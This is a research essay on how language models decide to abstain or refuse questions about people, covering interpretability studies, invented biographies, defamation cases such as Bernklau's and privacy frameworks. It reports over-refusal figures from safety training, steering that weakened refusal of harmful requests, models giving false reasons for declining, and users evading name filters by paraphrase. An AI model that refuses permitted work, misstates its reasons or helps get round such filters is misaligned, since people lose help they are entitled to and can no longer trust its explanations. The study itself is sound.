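To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal of which people it can recall facts about. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) identified one using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, some of which respond to recognisable things. Certain components were active when the model could recall facts about a person or film, and others when it could not. Strengthening the second kind could make the model decline questions about familiar names, and strengthening the first could make it invent details about unfamiliar ones. The components were already present before chat training, which seems to have made use of them.

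Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. By default, the model treated questions as ones it couldn't answer and names as ones it didn't know. Familiar names switched this default off, so when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. The researchers also asked about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined at first but began to invent answers once the researchers added internal signals of familiarity.

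This arrangement can fail because recognising a name doesn't mean knowing the particular fact the user wants. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that the model can invent an answer when it recognises someone but lacks the specific knowledge. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this without any intervention when a user asked it to name a paper by a researcher whose name it recognised.

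Suppose Anna Smith is a chemist whose name appears in the author lists of forty papers, but nobody has published anything about her life. A user asks where she studied and whether she is married.

1. The model has seen the name often enough to recognise it, so the default "can't answer" response switches off.
2. The model has no record of her education or marriage, but it has read a great deal about other chemists. A doctorate from a famous university and a husband in the same department are both plausible.
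3. Once the model has written the first invented detail, it continues from that text, so the later details fit the earlier ones. Kalai and colleagues cite previous research on this "snowballing".

The user gets a confident, consistent biography in which only the chemistry is true. This example is hypothetical, but researchers found something like the second step in the Michael Jordan case. Support for "basketball" came partly from his name and partly from a general tendency to name a sport when the question contained the word "sport". That tendency would presumably still produce a sport for an athlete the model only half recognizes.

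On this account, models should answer most accurately about celebrities, decline to answer about unknown people, and invent most about people in between. Kalai may be an example of the middle group, since he has published widely but his birthday is seldom in print. However, nobody has traced what happened inside DeepSeek-V3. Models could also invent answers about a private person who shares a celebrity's name, because the name would seem familiar.

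Anthropic's researchers say they chose examples where their method worked, and that it often fails. They are also unsure whether the model has real knowledge of what it knows or just guesses from how familiar a name is.

### Do the two checks share machinery?

Four studies from 2026 compared abstention with policy refusal inside models, all starting from the same measurement. Researchers average the numbers that make up a model's internal activity over questions it should decline, then subtract the average for questions it can answer. They do this separately for abstention and policy refusal, and each result is a direction. The cosine of the angle between the two directions measures how much they overlap. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

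Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In sets about how to find a phone number, for example, one question named a target that didn't exist, another named a real and sensitive one, and the other two were harmless and answerable. Twenty of the 213 sets concerned personal data.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) replaced the real names in factual questions with fictional ones, and separately compared harmful instructions with harmless ones. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for what three kinds of unanswerable question share: questions about a text that doesn't contain the answer, unsolvable mathematics problems, and questions with false premises.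 *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan) compared harmful requests with questions beyond the model's knowledge.

| Study | Main models | Overlap (cosine) | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 0.70 to 0.79 | The layer with the greatest overlap |
| Lim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 to 0.68 | A layer chosen for its effect on abstention |
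| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 0.19 | The layers where each direction had most effect |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 on average, at most 0.18 | Every layer |

Even a cosine of 0.19 is more than chance would produce. When Itai and colleagues compared their directions with random ones, the cosine was usually within about 0.02 of zero.

The choice of model can't explain all of the disagreement, because Lim and colleagues found an overlap of at least 0.25 in the same Llama model where Aaliyan never found more than 0.18. The questions probably matter more. Son and colleagues kept only the question sets where every model declined both the unanswerable version and the sensitive one, so both of their directions include the act of declining. Itai and colleagues used questions about fictional things regardless of whether the model abstained or made up an answer, so their abstention direction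 may partly represent unfamiliar names, which have little to do with harmful requests. Son and colleagues also reported the overlap at the layer where it peaked, which gives the highest possible figure.

When Son and colleagues steered models along either direction, the models generally declined more of the questions they could answer, although the effect in Gemma was small. The direction also affected the reason they gave. The two kinds of non-answer diverged mostly in the last layers, where abstention favoured words such as "presently" and policy refusal favoured words such as "legal" and "privacy". The researchers conclude that a model first commits to declining and then specifies why. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a wider range of refusals. The directions it tested differed less in whether they made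 the model decline than in how it declined, for example by citing a policy, asking for more context or deflecting.

The studies disagree about whether abstentions and policy refusals can change independently. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, changes that reduced abstention also led the models to answer between 72% and 100% of a set of harmful requests, almost all of which they normally refused. Itai and colleagues found that weakening policy refusals could lead models to invent answers. Asked who played a certain film character, Qwen3 4B at first replied that it didn't recall any such character, but after the change it confidently named an actress who doesn't exist. In Aaliyan's main experiment, by contrast, policy refusals fell from 98% to 16% while abstentions rose from 82% to 88%, an increase that could be due to chance.

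Most plausibly, the checks rely on different evidence but partly share the mechanism that turns a decision to decline into a reply. That would explain why the directions overlap only partly and why interfering with one check often affects the other. This explanation is less certain for commercial assistants, because all four studies used open models with at most 12 billion parameters, and most of the requests that the models should refuse had nothing to do with privacy.

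A model's internal activity can also mark a question as unanswerable without leading the model to refuse. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave models impossible mathematics and programming problems, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. The models' internal activity distinguished these from solvable problems before they wrote anything, yet they often answered. This signal was nearly unrelated to the direction for policy refusal. Du and Hu conclude that the models recognise the problem but don't connect this recognition to abstaining. They didn't test questions about people, but a model's activity might similarly indicate that it has no information about Anna while the model still invents a birthday for her.

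Son and colleagues also trained their models further, either to decline questions they couldn't answer or to refuse unsafe requests while still helping with safe ones. They then tested the models on trivia and on the safe questions from XSTEST, Röttger and colleagues' test of mistaken refusals. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Further training | Trivia right | Trivia wrong | Trivia declined | Safe requests refused |
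|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Abstention only | 52% | 9% | 40% | 60% |
| Policy refusal only | 49% | 19% | 32% | 12% |
| Abstention, then policy refusal | 57% | 12% | 30% | 15% |
| Policy refusal, then abstention | 42% | 8% | 50% | 75% |

Training in policy refusal made Llama decline nearly twice as many trivia questions, although trivia is harmless. Llama gave far fewer correct answers and about as many wrong ones, so it had become more reluctant to answer but no better at recognising what it didn't know. Qwen and Gemma also declined more trivia after this training, by 15 and 30 percentage points, but they gave fewer wrong answers. Training in abstention cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half but also made it refuse most safe requests.

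Training order mattered a great deal, and teaching abstention first gave the best overall balance in all three models. So a developer who trains only the knowledge check to reduce invented biographies could end up with a model that refuses to give out a health service's email address.

### When the stated reason is wrong

If a model computes whether to decline before it computes a reason, the reason can be wrong. Lim and colleagues asked Gemma 3 who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). When they pushed the model towards policy refusal, its reply was that an answer would involve sexually suggestive material. Pushing it towards abstention produced the reply that this was a trick question and that neither man had children. These artificially induced replies show that a model can give a false reason for not answering, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

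A model that cites privacy when it refuses a question may simply lack the information. This can mislead people. If a chat assistant with no information about Anna tells her employer, "I can't reveal Anna's diagnosis," the employer may conclude that she has one. Such a reply also makes the model seem to protect privacy more than it does. GPT-4's refusals in XSTEST to discuss fictional characters have a similar effect, because those characters have no privacy to protect.

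The assistant could avoid misleading anyone by stating its rule without making any claim about Anna. For example, "I don't discuss private people's health" is true whether or not it knows anything about her.

A model may also claim not to know something when its policy is to withhold it. A hospital's assistant might tell Anna's employer that it has no information about her health, even though it can read her record. This protects the diagnosis, but it is a lie. If the assistant mistook a nurse for an outsider and told her the same thing, the nurse might believe that Anna had no recorded illness and give her the wrong drug. If the assistant instead said that it couldn't discuss patients with the nurse, the nurse would know to check the record some other way.

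Asking the model why it declined is unlikely to reveal the real reason. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* explains that conversation alone can't distinguish a genuine report of an internal state from a confabulated one. The paper describes experiments that placed known concepts in models' internal activity and checked whether the models noticed. They sometimes noticed and named the concept, but this is far from showing that a model can reliably explain its refusals. A better test is to ask the same question about an invented person. If the model says it is protecting that person's diagnosis, the reason must be false.

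### Questions about the model itself

Users also ask the assistant personal questions about itself, such as "Are you married?" or "Where did you grow up?" Contextual integrity doesn't apply to these questions, because there is no subject whose information could reach the wrong recipient. The replies should be judged by whether they are true.

When a user asks an assistant whether it is married, "No, I'm an AI" is both true and helpful. Abstaining would be odd because the model has all the information it needs. "I'd rather keep my private life private" would be misleading, since it implies that the assistant has one. "Yes, for eleven years" would be a confabulation. Such an answer could come from training on text written by people, since a person who replies to this question usually has a marital status and a childhood. Developers therefore have to train the assistant to answer as an AI.

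Kalai and colleagues exclude fiction from their account of what assistants should avoid, and a user who asks the model to play a married detective wants to hear about the detective's wife. This exception doesn't apply when the user sincerely wants to know whether a companion chatbot has a husband, or whether they are talking to a person. A question about someone who works for the developer is about a real person, so both checks apply, as they would for Anna.

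"Do you get lonely?" is harder for a model to answer truthfully than "Are you married?" A model can answer the question about marriage from general facts about what it is, but an answer about loneliness would have to report an internal state. The user can't tell from the conversation whether that report is accurate.

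## Is a wrong or guessed personal detail a breach of privacy?

Suppose Anna has never been ill, but when her employer asks a chat assistant about her health, it makes up a course of treatment for breast cancer. No doctor, relative or web page supplied that detail. Under the theory of contextual integrity, whether privacy is breached depends on how personal information moves from one party to another, so it isn't clear that this counts as a breach. But the employer now believes something about Anna's health, and may act on it as if it had come from her medical record.

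### Distortion and the duty of accuracy

Daniel Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* includes the privacy problem of "distortion", in which false, misleading or out-of-context information gives others an unfair picture of a person. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines also called for accurate personal data. Accuracy is a principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and, in some circumstances, to have data erased. A hospital that records the wrong diagnosis for Anna breaches this principle even if nobody outside the hospital ever sees the record.

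Magnussen and Böhme argue in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* (2026) that privacy researchers have neglected the accuracy of personal data in language models. They checked several widely cited surveys of the field and found that none discussed it. Using documented cases and research on models' known weaknesses, they then sorted errors in personal data into eight kinds, several of which can occur in a single reply.

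| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The claim has no basis | Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who has no connection with any murder, is a convicted murderer |
| Role | The event is real, but the person's part in it is wrong | Brian Hood, who exposed a bribery scandal, took part in it |
| Relation | A real connection becomes a different one | Celina Euchner, who interviewed a rapper, is married to him |
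| Identity | The model confuses people with similar names | Two American senators called Grundy, a century apart, are one man |
| Time | The information is out of date or misdated | Nicola Sturgeon is still Scotland's first minister in December 2024 |
| Location | The place is wrong | Alice, from Cambridge in Massachusetts, lives in Britain |
| Context | Real words or events appear in the wrong setting | Bob Marley said in an interview that he shot a sheriff |
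| Inference | The model assumes a trait without evidence | Alice is a woman, so she is a mother |

Some of these errors involve a real information flow. If a model confuses two women called Anna Smith, it may reveal one woman's actual diagnosis but attribute it to the other. If it reports a marriage that ended years ago, it reveals something that was once true. Contextual integrity applies to those replies as usual, but it is harder to apply when the model has invented the detail entirely.

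Magnussen and Böhme also cite Nissenbaum in support of their position, but the part of the theory they describe concerns where information goes, not whether it is true. A better argument is that a privacy norm can govern answering a question as well as revealing a fact. An employer isn't entitled to an answer about Anna's diagnosis from a chat assistant, so an assistant that answers breaks the norm whether it found the diagnosis or made it up, and the employer cannot tell which it did.

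The norm permits an answer when Anna's nurse asks, but an invented answer is still wrong because hospitals share records on the understanding that they are accurate. Accuracy is therefore arguably part of the transmission principle. But if a colleague planning a party asks for Anna's birthday and gets the wrong date, the assistant has probably just made a mistake. This reading stretches Nissenbaum's definition of a flow a little, but it explains why some invented details look like privacy breaches and others don't.

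### Why not just call it defamation?

If Holmen really had murdered someone, his conviction would be on the public record, and a model that mentioned it might be doing nothing wrong. The claim is objectionable only because it is false, and defamation law deals with this problem. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) explains that English law defines defamation as publishing false information that tends to damage someone's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person.

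Binns and Edwards nevertheless consider defamation law an imperfect remedy. When they wrote, no British, American or EU court had directly decided whether a model's developer counts as the publisher of its replies. Since 2013, people who sue in England have also had to show serious harm. Developers can argue that nobody believes a chatbot that carries warnings about errors, but Binns and Edwards find this argument weak because people pay for these products and often read text without knowing that a model wrote it. In practice, damages also don't stop the model from repeating the claim to the next person who asks.

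Defamation law also does not cover falsehoods that harm people without discrediting them. In 2023 the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff found that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead. This would make a poor defamation case because a false report of death does not discredit him, although he would presumably lose clients who believed it. Hanff's complaint is straightforward under the accuracy principle, as is one from noyb, a European privacy organisation, which asked OpenAI to correct a wrong date of birth.

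The case of the Spanish engineer whose phone number Gemini gave out as a pharmacy's is harder to classify. The replies contained no claims about him, so they neither distorted his image nor defamed him. But strangers received his real number without his agreement. If the model had learned the number from an old web page, this was an improper flow. If it produced the digits by chance, there was no earlier flow whose norms it could have violated, and the engineer suffered an intrusion that contextual integrity doesn't describe well.

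### A reporter accused of the crimes he covered

In August 2024 Martin Bernklau, a veteran court reporter from Tübingen in Germany, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how the chatbot had picked up the articles on his culture blog. Copilot falsely said that he had a conviction for child abuse, had escaped from a psychiatric hospital and had exploited grieving women as an undertaker. It called it "unfortunate" that someone with such a criminal past had a family. It also gave his full address, his phone number and a route planner (The Decoder, *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*).

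Other people had committed the crimes that Copilot attributed to Bernklau. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the crimes came from cases he had reported on, and Copilot had confused him with the accused. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) attributes the error to the statistical basis of language models, which linked him to the crimes because his byline appeared on many articles about them. Language models could make the same mistake about lawyers and judges, whose names also appear beside other people's crimes.

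Bernklau told the German broadcaster SWR that this seriously violated his human dignity, as Futurism reported. He had suffered two separate wrongs. The false claims that he had been convicted were a distortion and probably defamatory. The address and phone number were correct, and giving them to anyone who typed his name was an information flow in the ordinary sense. Each made the other worse, since a reader who believed he was a child abuser would also have known where he lived. A safeguard that checked only the request would have missed both, because he had typed nothing more sensitive than his name and location, so Copilot would have had to check its own reply.

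Microsoft tried to remove the false claims, but they reportedly came back, according to the AI Incident Database's *Martin Bernklau* page. Microsoft also used a filter that stopped Copilot from mentioning Bernklau's name. In May 2026, the broadcaster DW revisited the case in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026), presenting it as an example of the dangers of weak regulation.

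Holmen's case mixed true and false details even more closely. In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had described him as the murderer of two of his sons. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which made it hard to dismiss as being about another man with the same name. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced the story. But noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the information.

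### What does blocking a name cost?

OpenAI also seems to have blocked Hanff's name. When he asked the company to erase his data, it responded with what he described as a filter that kept ChatGPT from answering requests that mentioned him. Hanff considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with the training data about him. Binns and Edwards found no sign that OpenAI had done so.

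A name filter checks a request or reply for a particular name and stops the reply if the name appears. This is quick, and silence is clearly better than repeating a false accusation of child abuse. But the filter also harms Bernklau, because someone who asks about his court reports or blog gets no answer, and neither does an editor who is thinking of hiring him. He published that work for strangers to read, so each refusal to discuss it is an over-refusal. The harm grows as people use chatbots instead of search engines.

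A user may get round the filter by describing the person instead of naming them, for example as "the court reporter from Tübingen", just as they may with a model trained to refuse a name. Magnussen and Böhme add that blocking answers about people takes away their control over how others see them. Bernklau needed Copilot to describe him correctly, but the filter blocked answers about him instead.

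Search engines can be more precise. Under European law, people can ask Google to remove particular web addresses from the results for their name and leave the rest. According to Staufer, Google receives about 47,000 such requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals. A language model has no list of addresses to edit, because what it learned about a person is spread across its internal numbers.

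Developers could use machine unlearning methods, which reduce the influence of the disputed text with less computation than retraining. These methods tend to make the model worse at other things. They also only suppress information, whereas Bernklau needed a correction. Binns and Edwards describe one possible way to correct a model. Researchers have located the parts of a model that produce a particular fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and changed them so that the model gives a different answer however someone phrases the question. In late 2024 it was unclear whether this would work for everyone who might ask for a correction.

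Prevention may be easier. Magnussen and Böhme suggest penalising wrong answers about people more heavily than other errors during training, or training models to decline questions about people who aren't famous. Kalai and colleagues thought it impractical to match penalties to the harm in every use, but a single higher penalty for wrong claims about people would be much simpler. Refusing every question about people who aren't famous would, like the filter, hide the work they want others to find.

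### When the guess is right

The rights to correction and erasure apply only to personal data, and regulators disagree about whether a model contains any. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that models hold only fragments of words and the statistical links between them. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious, saying that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Binns and Edwards reject most of Hamburg's argument because statistical links can carry information about a person. For example, the phrase "2008 US Presidential Election winner" often comes just before "Obama".

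Binns and Edwards accept the argument in one situation. Suppose a model has read nothing about anyone called Mia Müller, but its training text happened to link both "Mia" and "Müller" with lying. If it then writes that Mia Müller has lied, they would say that the sentence refers to nobody, even if real Mia Müllers exist. This is hard to accept if the question came from the employer of a real Mia Müller, who has her in mind and will take the answer to be about her.

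Guesses of this kind are often right. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested what models link to a name across 50 attributes, from eye colour to medical conditions. For each attribute, they wrote up to five unfinished sentences, such as "Jane Doe's residence is", added two letters or digits, and told the model to complete the last word. The two characters were either the start of the true answer or one of 20 random pairs. They treated the model as confident if it repeatedly gave the same answer.

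They first compared how eight models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3, Cohere's Command A and three small open models) responded to the names of 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The models were generally more confident about the famous people. For that group, about 83% of the birth dates and 88% of the sexual orientations that GPT-4o selected were correct. Medical conditions and step-parents were among the attributes that models got wrong most often. Confident answers could also be wrong, as when models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" as someone's handedness.

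The researchers then recruited 303 residents of 19 EU countries. Each participant entered their own name, chose three attributes and judged GPT-4o's answers. The model's top answer was right 45% of the time, and at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 attributes: the first six in the table, plus facial hair, awards, languages spoken, citizenship and place of education.

| Attribute | People who chose it | Top answer correct | Judged a privacy violation |
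|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 3% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 10% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 2% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 2% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% | 0% |
| Number of children | 21 | 48% | 10% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% | 4% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 2% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% | 11% |

Some of these successes are less impressive than they look, because the correct number of people killed was presumably zero and the figure for awards comes from only three people. GPT-4o got none of the nine medical conditions right, and only 3 of the 40 names of spouses, children, parents and siblings. A model like this would be far more likely to make up an illness for an ordinary person like Anna than to reveal a real one.

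The researchers also used GPT-4o through its API, which has fewer safety filters than the chat product, and asked it to complete sentences instead of answering questions. The results therefore show what the model could produce, but not how often ChatGPT would have given users the same details. All eight models are now old.

### Memory or a good guess?

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model has learned anything about the person. Suppose 90 of 100 people are heterosexual. A program that always answers "heterosexual" is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about any of them, so GPT-4o's 84% could easily have come from guessing the commonest answer. A fairer measure is how far the model improves on a baseline that needs no knowledge of the individual:

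gain = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A gain of 0 means no improvement over the baseline, and 1 means perfect accuracy. About 62% of the participants were men, so always answering "male" would give a baseline of about 0.62. GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.94 gives a gain of (0.94 − 0.62)/0.38 = 0.84. The model was clearly using some information, but this could have been just the first name. If a list of first names and their usual genders also scored 0.94, the gain over that list would be 0, and there would be no sign of memory.

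Birth dates are different because the chance of guessing a full date correctly is less than 1 in 35,000. GPT-4o gives the right dates for most of the famous people, so it must have learned them from text about those people.

Staufer and Morehouse also argue that GPT-4o did more than name the most common trait, because it was often right about participants with blue eyes, although brown eyes are more common worldwide. Their method may explain this result, however. The prompts for a blue-eyed participant included "bl", the first two letters of the true answer. The prompts for a brown-eyed participant never included "bl", because the random letter pairs always contained a vowel. A model could complete "bl" as "blue" without linking anything to the name. The researchers adjusted each answer's probability by subtracting how strongly the model gave the same answer for an unnamed person, but this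 adjusted probability had only 5% of the weight in the final ranking. The other 95% depended on how often the answer appeared.

Staufer's earlier method also compared each name with similar ones, as a safeguard against mistaking guesses for knowledge. Suppose a model's score for "Portuguese" as João Silva's native language is 5 points higher than for an unnamed person. The method subtracts whatever increase similar names produce. If they also raise the score by 5 points, nothing remains, and the model was guessing from the name. If they don't raise it at all, the full 5 points remain as evidence that the model has learned something about him. The 2026 audit used only the comparison with an unnamed person.

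In a follow-up, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, concede that the output alone cannot show whether a model remembered a fact or inferred it. The participants' own reports provide some further evidence:

- Accuracy was 50% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% among those who didn't. This suggests inference from names.
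- Accuracy was 61% for details that participants had seen or put online, and 32% for the rest. This could be memory, but people may also be more likely to post details that are easy to guess, such as their gender.
- Accuracy was 46% for people with rare names and 50% for those with common ones. A rare name should make it easier to recall facts about one particular person, so this counts slightly against memory.

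Most of GPT-4o's success with ordinary people therefore probably came from names and common traits.

### Which answers did people object to?

Participants said that 87% of the answers did not violate their privacy and 4% did, and they were unsure about the rest. Whether an answer was correct made little difference, since they called only 5% of the correct answers violations. They objected more often to answers about sexual orientation, but only 6 of 61 people did so.

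These figures probably understate what people would mind. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 155 people said they would be most concerned if a model knew or made up their phone number, residence or medical condition, but fewer than 3% of participants in the main study chose to test their phone number or a medical condition. Each participant also asked about themselves, so nobody else learned anything. Someone who doesn't mind a model guessing their sexual orientation may feel very differently if their employer gets the same answer, and the participants weren't asked about that.

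Despite their indifference to the answers, 72% wanted models to erase or correct the personal data the models generate. Some said the data belonged to them, and others worried about misuse or errors. This is consistent with finding few violations, because a person can accept one harmless reply and still want a say in what the model outputs about them to others. But the question came with an explanation of the right to erasure and no mention of any downside, such as disappearing from a chatbot's answers altogether, so it was easy to agree.

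Staufer and Morehouse recommend treating a model's consistent claims about a person as personal data, whether or not they are true. People would have limited rights to correct or erase these claims, but not guesses that change from one attempt to the next. This distinction makes sense for correction, since a developer can hardly correct a claim that the model doesn't repeat. But it is a poor guide to what the model should output, because Anna could lose her job over one reply to her employer even if the next attempt gave a different answer.

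The source of an answer should matter much less for whether a model refuses. If a stranger asks whether Anna is gay, the model might base its answer on an old web page, her name or the most common orientation. The stranger can't tell which, and may believe the answer regardless, so the model should decline to answer in all three cases. If the stranger asks about her eye colour, it is enough for the model to say "I don't know".

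## How could refusal rules about people be given a principled basis?

A developer can tell a model to decline when a stranger asks whether Anna is gay, but a rule given without a reason doesn't help the model decide other cases. Nissenbaum (2007) criticized many philosophical theories of privacy for failing when a practice threatens privacy but also does some good. The result, she wrote, tends to be "a struggle among stakeholders" over whose interests a policy should serve. She proposed a procedure for judging new practices instead.

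### Judging a new practice

*A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) explains the procedure's nine steps, which are roughly as follows.

1. Describe the practice as a set of information flows.
2. Work out which social setting it belongs to.
3. Identify the subjects, senders and recipients.
4. Identify the transmission principles.
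5. Find the settled norms of that setting, and note where the practice departs from them.
6. Decide provisionally whether the practice breaches those norms.
7. Consider its effects on such things as freedom, power, fairness and democracy.
8. Ask what those effects mean for the purposes of the setting, such as healing in medicine.
9. Recommend keeping, changing or rejecting the practice.

Transmission principles are the hardest part to pin down, and Kumar and colleagues suggest a way to find them. In interviews with users of Fitbit activity trackers, they looked for remarks that amounted to "this information flow is fine if...". One person would give a doctor the data if the doctor needed it for treatment. Another wanted something in return from an insurer, such as lower premiums. Both recipients work in health care, but doctors use the data to treat people and insurers use it to set prices,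 so people attached different conditions. A developer could write refusal rules in the same form. Completing "The assistant may share a diagnosis if..." requires the developer to state a condition, which listing sensitive topics does not.

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider give a shorter version in *Privacy in Context*, an online glossary with the same title as the 2010 book. A flow may conform to the norms, breach them, or not be covered by any norm. If it conforms, the analysis ends. Otherwise, the flow needs further evaluation, much as in steps 7 to 9.

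Stopping the evaluation once an answer conforms to existing norms saves work, but it also approves answers that follow a bad norm everyone accepts, such as a local belief that parents should know if their adult child is gay. Developers should therefore do the full evaluation whenever an answer could do serious harm, even if it conforms.

*Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technologies* goes further and argues that contextual integrity can judge such technologies only in retrospect. It warns that two weak points, the comparison with existing practice and the reliance on the prevailing norm, can each make a harmful technology look legitimate. Chat assistants are easy to compare to the wrong thing. If an assistant resembles a librarian, it should help almost anyone find almost anything, but if it resembles a private detective, it should ask why the client wants to know.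 This is a good reason to distrust a quick verdict that a new flow is "just like" an old one, but a weaker reason to drop the procedure, since the later steps don't depend on finding a precedent.

### One question, four askers

The cases below all involve the question "Has she had cancer?" In the first three, the question is about Anna, a hospital patient, and the assistant belongs to her hospital and can read her record. In the fourth, it is about a former head of state, and a public chat assistant is searching published sources.

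| Asker | Existing norm | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor treating Anna | Doctors receive what they need for treatment | Conforms | Answer |
| Anna's sister | Anna decides which relatives the hospital tells | Conforms if Anna has agreed, otherwise a breach | Answer only if Anna has agreed |
| Anna's colleague | Hospitals do not inform a patient's workplace | Breach | Decline |
| Biographer | Historians may use published evidence, but a machine that gathers it for anyone is new | Partly a gap | Answer from sources if the illness bears on her time in office |

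The colleague's case is easy, because curiosity or even kindness weighs little against the risk that Anna loses a promotion. The sister has a better claim. If Anna hasn't agreed, the sister's worry has to be weighed against Anna's freedom to choose who knows and against the purpose of medicine, since patients who expect a hospital to inform their families may hide symptoms from it. On balance, the assistant should decline and suggest that the sister ask Anna.

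A hereditary cancer would make this harder, because the sister might need a test. Sophia Wushanley discussed a similar case, of a patient with an infectious disease, at the symposium that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report on. She argued that other goods, such as public safety, sometimes justify a loss of privacy. A hospital could make an exception for such cases, but a doctor should apply it, after checking the facts and speaking to Anna.

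In the biographer's case, the evaluation has to consider democracy, which hardly matters in the other three. Voters have an interest in whether a leader was fit to govern, and a leader who hides an illness uses power to keep them from judging that. This supports reporting what reliable sources have published about an illness in office, but not repeating rumours or describing the illnesses of the leader's children.

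European law contains a similar test. In the European Court of Justice's *Case C-131/12* (2014), usually called Google Spain, a man wanted Google to stop listing old newspaper notices about his debts when people searched for his name. According to Judging the Charter, a guide to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the court decided that a search company's economic interest cannot by itself justify a serious interference with someone's privacy. The person's rights also generally override the interest of internet users, but this depends on the nature of the information, how sensitive it is for the person's private life, and the public's interest in having it, which can vary with the person's role in public life.

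The court considered the interests of internet users as a group, not who was searching, so its test is useful for a public chat assistant, which usually can't tell who is asking. The public has a strong interest in a head of state's illness while in office, less in one from twenty years before, and none in Anna's. The ruling was about lists of search results. An assistant that writes a connected account of someone's life intrudes more, so the case for protecting private people from it is probably stronger. But the test would give the wrong answer in a hospital, where Anna's doctor needs her diagnosis even though the public has no interest in it.

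### What if the model can't tell who is asking?

The table of askers assumes that the assistant knows which of them it is dealing with. A public chat assistant sees only the typed words, so it has to choose one reply for everyone who might send them. Let *s* be the share of askers whom the norm entitles to an answer, *B* the benefit when one of them gets it, and *H* the harm when someone else does. Answering is better than refusing, on average, if

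*sB* > (1 − *s*)*H*, which means *s* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

*B* includes only the benefit to askers who are entitled to the information, so a stalker's satisfaction adds nothing to it. The ratios below are invented, but they show how quickly the threshold rises.

| Request | Harm of a wrong disclosure, compared with the benefit of a right one | Share of proper askers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Work email that an academic published for readers | One tenth | 9% |
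| A private person's birthday | Equal | 50% |
| A private person's diagnosis | 9 times | 90% |
| A private person's home address | 99 times | 99% |

A rare but terrible outcome can decide whether answering does more good than harm. Suppose one person in 1,000 is hiding from a violent former partner, and finding that person does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary address lookup does good. Those cases alone make the average harm 100 times the benefit, so answering is justified only if more than 99% of the people asking for addresses are entitled to them. The benefit may also be smaller than it looks. For example, a nurse who can open a patient's chart loses almost nothing when a public chatbot refuses to discuss that patient.

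A user's claim about who they are is weak evidence, and checking their identity helps much more than reading their story carefully. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people ask a public assistant about patients' diagnoses, and 20 of them are nurses treating those patients. Eighteen of the nurses say so, and 49 of the other 980 people falsely claim the same. Only 27% of these 67 claims are true, far below the 90% needed. If word spreads that saying "I'm her nurse" works and half of the outsiders start saying it, the figure drops to under 4%. With a hospital login that admitted all 20 nurses and one impostor, 95% of the people admitted would be nurses.

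Nobody knows the values of *s*, *B* and *H* for most requests, and anyone who considers privacy a right will object to trading Anna's safety for other people's convenience. The calculation is more defensible as a minimum requirement, because an answer that fails it does more harm than good whether or not privacy is a right. Since an answer that passes may still wrong someone, a developer should then consider whether the people harmed ever share in the benefit.

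### When a refusal gives the answer away

If a hospital's assistant refuses only when a patient is ill, its refusals reveal who is ill. An employer with 200 staff, four of whom have cancer, could identify all four by asking the assistant about each staff member.

Adding some refusals at random isn't enough. If the assistant also refuses for half of the 196 healthy employees, a refusal now marks 102 people, of whom four are ill. The chance that a refused name belongs to someone with cancer is 3.9%, about double the 2% that the employer would have assumed before asking. The employer learns nothing from a refusal only if

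P(refusal | ill) = P(refusal | healthy).

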